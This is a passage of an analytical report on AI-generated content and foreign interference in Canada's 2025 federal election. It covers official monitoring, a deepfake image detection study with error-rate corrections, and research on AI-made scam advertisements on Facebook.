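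Conservative members of Parliament accused officials of playing down what they had found. One of them, Blaine Calkins, compared the system to a smoke detector with no alarm. Cooper said that the WeChat articles had mostly praised Carney, while the government's news release made Carney look like a target. Morrison told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that officials had found only two articles, one somewhat positive and the other much more negative, and had publicised them because of their link to a foreign state, not their content.

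The Panel's main defence is that publicity can help the attacker. It left Tay's name out of a 31 March briefing on transnational repression because the posts were getting little attention, and it wanted to avoid spreading them and to protect Tay's privacy. By 17 April it had decided that enough incidents had accumulated to justify telling the public, and officials did so four days later, a week before the vote.

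This is a good reason not to publicize an obscure post during a campaign. It is much weaker after the election, as Conservative member Grant Jackson pointed out when he asked only for the number of targeted seats. Lloyd's concern about protecting investigations still applied, though it is hard to see how a single number would expose an investigation.

CSE had conflicting interests in what the task force found about AI. As one of the agencies protecting the election, it would look better if little had gone wrong, but evidence of China or Russia using AI would have supported its forecast. The task force, which included CSE, published a finding that made the forecast look worse, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

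### The record since the election

The task force has since monitored several by-elections. Before the August 2025 vote in Battle River–Crowfoot, an Alberta riding, it thought Russia might run an opportunistic campaign but would attract little attention, as in the general election. It observed no interference, according to the SITE Task Force's *Threats to the Battle River—Crowfoot by election* (2025), published that November. It also observed none in three by-elections in Ontario and Quebec, according to its *Threats to the Scarborough Southwest (ON), Terrebonne (QC), University—Rosedale (ON) by-elections* (2026). Neither report mentions AI. A foreign state has much less to gain from a few seats than from a general election, so these results are a poor guide to the next general election.

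Two of CSE's annual reports each cover part of the campaign. *Annual Report 2024–2025* (Communications Security Establishment Canada, 2025), which covers the year to 31 March 2025, repeats the main findings of the 2025 update. It also reports that news coverage of the findings reached an estimated audience of more than 13 million, and that the update's own page had almost 2,000 visits in its first week. The next annual report (Communications Security Establishment Canada, 2026), released on 29 June 2026, covers the following 12 months, including election day.

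The Government of Canada's *Protecting Canada's general elections* page lists no newer edition of the forecast. In February 2026, Bridget Walshe of the Cyber Centre told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that CSE usually publishes the forecast every two years but released the 2025 edition early because AI threats were growing. Walshe also said that CSE had looked at more than 200 elections for that edition, although the published count is 151.

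The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)* has replaced the rules under which the Panel worked. It keeps the high threshold for a public announcement, lists a wider range of responses, and adds a sixth Panel member from outside government. The Clerk had proposed such a member to the parties and Senate leaders in March 2025, but not all of them agreed. The new Panel can operate without one if they don't all agree again.

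*Ottawa's Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, a critique published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the fix as the same basic idea under a new name. It welcomes the planned increase in funding for the Rapid Response Mechanism, which does the monitoring, to C$31.5 million over five years, up from C$13.4 million in its 2022 funding.

The new directive also weakens outside review. The old one required an independent assessment after every general election, and the Privy Council Office promised to publish the 2025 assessment. The new directive drops this requirement and leaves the Panel to report on its own work. The Government of Canada's page about the new system, *Keeping Canada's Election Free and Fair*, links to assessments from 2020 and 2021 but to none of the 2025 election. An independent reviewer with access to the classified report could check how much AI use the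 task force had seen and dismissed as insignificant.

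## What independent researchers measured

Government monitors were looking for hostile states, while two teams of Canadian researchers studied how much AI-made content circulated during the election, regardless of who made it. The teams mostly looked at different things. One measured images on three social media platforms and concluded that the AI-made ones had modest reach. The other followed the campaign across many more platforms and called AI-generated misinformation widespread.

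### Counting fake images

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The posts date from 24 to 29 April 2025, from the last days of the campaign to the day after the vote. On X, they searched for keywords such as "carney" and "#cdnpoli", and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

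They then ran every image through a detector, a machine learning model that estimates whether an image is AI-generated. They had trained it on more than five million images, mostly from their own collection of about three million real pictures and one million synthetic ones. Image generators had made the synthetic pictures from the real ones' captions, so both sets show similar subjects. The model therefore has to learn the traces that generators leave and can't rely on the subject of an image, such as whether it shows a politician.

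The detector flagged 5.9% of the images. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

Those rates include the detector's mistakes. The researchers tested it on hand-checked images from the same social media data, 1,057 real and 163 fake. It caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. If *p* is the true share of fakes, the share it flags is 0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*). Setting that equal to 5.9% gives a true share of about 6.6%.

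The detector wrongly flags only about 0.8% of real images, but roughly one in eight of its flags is false because real images greatly outnumber fakes. Among 1,000 images, about 934 would be real. The detector would flag about 59 images in total, including seven or eight real ones. The share of flags that are false differs considerably between platforms.

| Platform | Posts | Flagged | Estimated true share | Flags that are false |
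|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 7.9% | 9.1% | 9% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 36% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 23% |
| All | 187,778 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13% |

Livernoche and colleagues described their estimates as conservative because the detector misses some fakes. This is true of the estimates for X and for the total. On Bluesky, where fakes are rarer, false alarms outnumber missed fakes, so the published rate is probably a little too high.

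These corrections are uncertain. The 0.8% error rate comes from about eight mistakes among the 1,057 real test images, which is too small a sample to rule out a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the true share of fakes would be about 5.7%, and nearly a quarter of the flags would be false. The researchers could also test the detector only on fakes they had identified, so it may do worse on the most convincing ones.

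### Who posted the images and who saw them

The researchers labelled each flagged post's purpose by giving its image and text to a vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret pictures and text together. The model sorted the posts into seven categories: defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated (realistic or news-like images), hateful, benign (satire, for example) and non-political. The labels describe what a post appears to convey, because the researchers did not ask posters what they meant. They reported no manual check of the labels.

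A second language model classified each author's political leaning from their five most recent posts. The researchers checked 200 authors by hand and found the labels accurate, but the model labelled many authors "unknown" because five posts often gave no clue to their leaning.

Right-leaning accounts had 9.2% of their images flagged, against 3.9% for left-leaning accounts. Much of that gap reflects which platforms the accounts used. X had the most fakes and most of the right-leaning accounts' posts, while more than half of the left-leaning accounts' posts were on Bluesky. On X alone, the rates were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones. On Bluesky, left-leaning accounts had a slightly higher rate, at 2.0% against 1.7%.

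Benign and non-political posts made up 49.4% of the flagged images, although the paper calls this "most." Many of the non-political "deepfakes" were only logo edits or overlays.

Six months later, Livernoche and colleagues compared view counts on X. Deepfakes made up 7.9% of the posts there but had drawn only 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones had drawn 0.1%. The average deepfake post drew about one-seventeenth as many views as the average post without one. X does not seem to have suppressed deepfakes, since 13.8% of deepfake posts had disappeared by then, nearly the same as the 13.0% of other posts.

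A more likely reason is that the accounts posting the most deepfakes had few followers, while accounts with many followers seldom posted any. The low figures therefore don't show that a deepfake would fail if a popular account shared it. Realistic fabricated images were less common, but they drew more views than most other political deepfakes. The researchers thought a few credible fakes were more dangerous than many crude ones.

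The study is little help in assessing CSE's forecast about hostile states because it did not try to identify foreign actors. To limit spam, the researchers left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which may also have removed newly made bots. They studied only still images over six days, and did not cover Facebook, TikTok or WeChat.

### The scam advertisements

The other team, at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, found that the most troubling use of AI was on Facebook. Its main report is *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025). Researchers at McGill University and the University of Toronto lead the Observatory, and the federal government partly funded the project.

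The team surveyed about 200 Canadians a day during the campaign, collecting 6,955 responses, and questioned 2,078 of the same people again in May. It also gathered posts from politicians, news outlets and influencers, took tips from the public, and ran social media accounts under invented identities to learn what different kinds of Canadians would see. It logged 35 incidents and rated two "moderate" and none "major". Canadian influencers mostly drove one of the two, a surge in claims of election fraud that had little to do with AI. The other was a wave of fraudulent advertisements.

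A typical advertisement looked like a report from CBC or CTV, two of Canada's main broadcasters, and some carried a deepfake video of Mark Carney. People who clicked reached a fake news article in which a party leader revealed a secret investment platform. The article linked to a form for contact details and a first payment, usually about $350. In one fake CBC article, Jagmeet Singh, then leader of the New Democratic Party, claimed to live off the daily income from such a platform.

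The SITE Task Force also saw criminals using the likenesses of Carney and Singh to promote scams and cryptocurrencies, sometimes through fake news articles, according to Unpublished's *China and Russia tried to interfere in last election* (2025). The Privy Council Office reported that the Panel left cyber crime incidents to the agencies responsible for them. CSE had called election scams likely.

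The scammers wanted money, but their material became more political as the campaign went on. It followed the news, from American tariffs to the leaders' debate to the results, and many of the headlines favoured the Liberals. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) quoted advertisements in which Carney "destroys" the arguments of Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. Other advertisements showed party leaders under arrest, beaten or shot.

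By 18 April the Observatory's researchers had found more than 40 Facebook pages running these advertisements, along with seven deepfake videos of Carney. They eventually found 100 pages active during the election and more than 100 others in the following month. They relied on scrolling, keyword searches and tips, which could not reveal the full number of pages.

The researchers also could not measure the audience well, because Meta, which owns Facebook, publishes viewing figures only for advertisements labelled as political, and the scammers rarely used the label. One page that used it spent about C$1,000 on five advertisements and got around 10,000 views. The researchers estimated that the largest advertisement they saw had more than 100,000 views, based on its reactions and comments.

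### What the survey can and cannot show

In the survey, 24% of Canadians reported seeing a post or web page in the past month that falsely imitated a real news source, and another 24% were unsure. This is the best available evidence that many people saw such material, but the question did not mention AI, investment scams or Facebook, so a crude handmade imitation would also count. The figure therefore can't support the claim in the same team's later brief that one in four Canadians had encountered "these fake ads".

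Among those who reported seeing an imitation, 58% recognised it immediately and 42% only later. The Media Ecosystem Observatory concluded from this that most Canadians could apparently spot the fakes, though its researchers acknowledged that people who never realised a page was fake could not report having seen one. If everyone who was unsure had in fact seen an imitation and missed it, the share who recognised it immediately would fall to 29%.

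The researchers read 770 comments under the advertisements, and about three-quarters called the content fake. These comments have a similar problem, because people who spot a scam may be more inclined to comment than those who believe it, and the victims may have clicked through instead.

### Who was behind the scams, and what Meta did

Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, tried to trace the scams' operators through 83 Facebook pages. Among the pages still online, nearly 40% gave no location and none claimed to be in Canada. The rest most often named the United States, followed by Ukraine and Vietnam, but Meta does not verify these locations. Eleven of the 14 websites the team checked delivered their pages from California through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites around the world, so that location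 reveals little about who ran them.

Several of the websites showed the scam only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses. One showed these visitors a fake article about Singh, while visitors from six other places, including the United States, France and Hong Kong, saw a harmless 2015 story about a musical performance. The researchers worried that the operators might be singling out Canada.

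A less alarming explanation, which the evidence seems to support, is that an international fraud business was adapting its material to each market. Hiding the scam from everyone outside Canada would also hide it from foreign moderators and investigators. Some of the same Facebook pages ran similar scams in several countries, and the Central Bank of Ireland had warned in December 2024 about Quantum AI, one of the platforms later advertised to Canadians. The Media Ecosystem Observatory noted some evidence of Russian involvement but did not identify the operators or connect them to the Russian state.

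Meta told the press that such advertisements broke its rules and that it was investigating. It had disabled about 40% of the known pages by 16 April and about half by 25 April, and more than a third were still online at the end of the campaign. New pages with the same material appeared daily. The scammers zoomed in slightly on a video or added bands at its edges, which is enough to get past a filter that looks for exact copies.

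Meta also relied on advertisers to declare whether their advertisements were political and whether they contained AI-made material, though fraudsters have every reason not to. To show that automatic checks were possible, Lavigne and colleagues gave 90 screenshots to a small AI model that runs on a laptop. It identified 94% of the advertisements with political content and 90% of those showing politicians. These results make Meta's reliance on self-declaration hard to defend. However, a filter for all of Facebook would also have to avoid blocking many legitimate advertisements, and a test on 90 screenshots can't show whether it would.

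### Bots, false fortunes and foreign states

The most credible case of bot activity that the Media Ecosystem Observatory found involved false claims that Carney had ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender. People spread AI-generated pictures of the two men together, alongside real photographs of Carney with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell at a music festival in 2013. The story drew more than 19 million views on X, and a heckler raised it at a Carney rally.

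The researchers looked for accounts that shared the same links, posted implausibly often or had since been suspended by X. One account had posted the same message hundreds of times in early March, before the story spread widely. But the suspicious accounts together drew only 0.73% of the story's views, or roughly 140,000. Popular right-wing influencers brought it most of its audience, as American commentators had done for the fake video about Tim Walz in 2024. The bots mostly copied text or quoted other people's posts, and the researchers did not show that the bots used AI to write anything.

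Another falsehood, that Poilievre had assets of $25 million, spread without any evident plan. It appeared in AI-generated articles, among other invented figures about the leaders' wealth. Indian newspapers republished some of the figures, and chatbots kept repeating the claims after Canadian journalists had corrected them. Officials had warned that Russia might fill the web with material for chatbots to pick up, but ordinary low-quality websites could evidently have the same effect. The Media Ecosystem Observatory included the case in its discussion of Indian influence, which seems doubtful because the articles came from Canada and the newspapers may only have been careless.

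Overall, the researchers found no evidence of "material covert foreign interference", which fits the official finding on hostile states. They were less worried than the government about the WeChat account Youli-Youmian. Only four of its 93 posts in March concerned Canada, and those drew normal engagement for the account. The researchers saw no misleading narratives and no clear preference for a party. However, they reviewed only the account's own posts, while the task force suspected coordination partly because 30 smaller accounts had boosted them.

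The Observatory could use only public information, and it called researchers' access to platform data in Canada the worst in at least a decade. It suspected considerably more bot activity than it could see. A well-hidden operation could have escaped both the Observatory and the government, so the Observatory's finding supports the government's less than a second independent search normally would.

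### How AI content could be both widespread and little seen

The Media Ecosystem Observatory called AI use widespread because it found many kinds, including scam advertisements, fake news sites, memes and deepfakes, in many places. It did not estimate what share of election content was AI-generated, but its researchers thought people had created most of it. They also described convincing political deepfakes as rare. On TikTok, about 30% of nearly 700 accounts that often posted about the election were either "faceless" (anonymous) or mainly published AI-generated material, so that figure may include accounts that did not use AI.

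The image study, by contrast, measured shares of posts and views. Its sample excluded Facebook, where the scams were concentrated. Its detector examined only still images, so it would have missed the deepfake videos of Carney. The study also began on 24 April, weeks after the Epstein story had spread.

Even on the same platform, deepfakes that make up a tiny share of views can reach many people. If harmful deepfakes make up 0.1% of views and are spread evenly, someone who scrolls past 1,000 election images will see one on average, and could truthfully report having seen a political deepfake.

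The two teams largely agree about the effect on the election. Livernoche and colleagues judged the influence of synthetic images to be limited, and the Media Ecosystem Observatory thought the immediate impact of AI misinformation was low. The Observatory's warning that the problem "could be catastrophic" is a prediction about future elections, which its 2025 data can't test.

### Sexual deepfakes

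Neither team measured sexual deepfakes of candidates. The image study had no category for them, and none of the 14 minor and moderate incidents that the Media Ecosystem Observatory described centred on one. Searching public posts for party leaders' names and election hashtags can easily miss images shared in private groups or on pornography sites, so their absence from both reports is weak evidence that candidates were spared. To test CSE's forecast that such images would keep spreading unless the rules changed, researchers would need other methods, such as a confidential survey of candidates.
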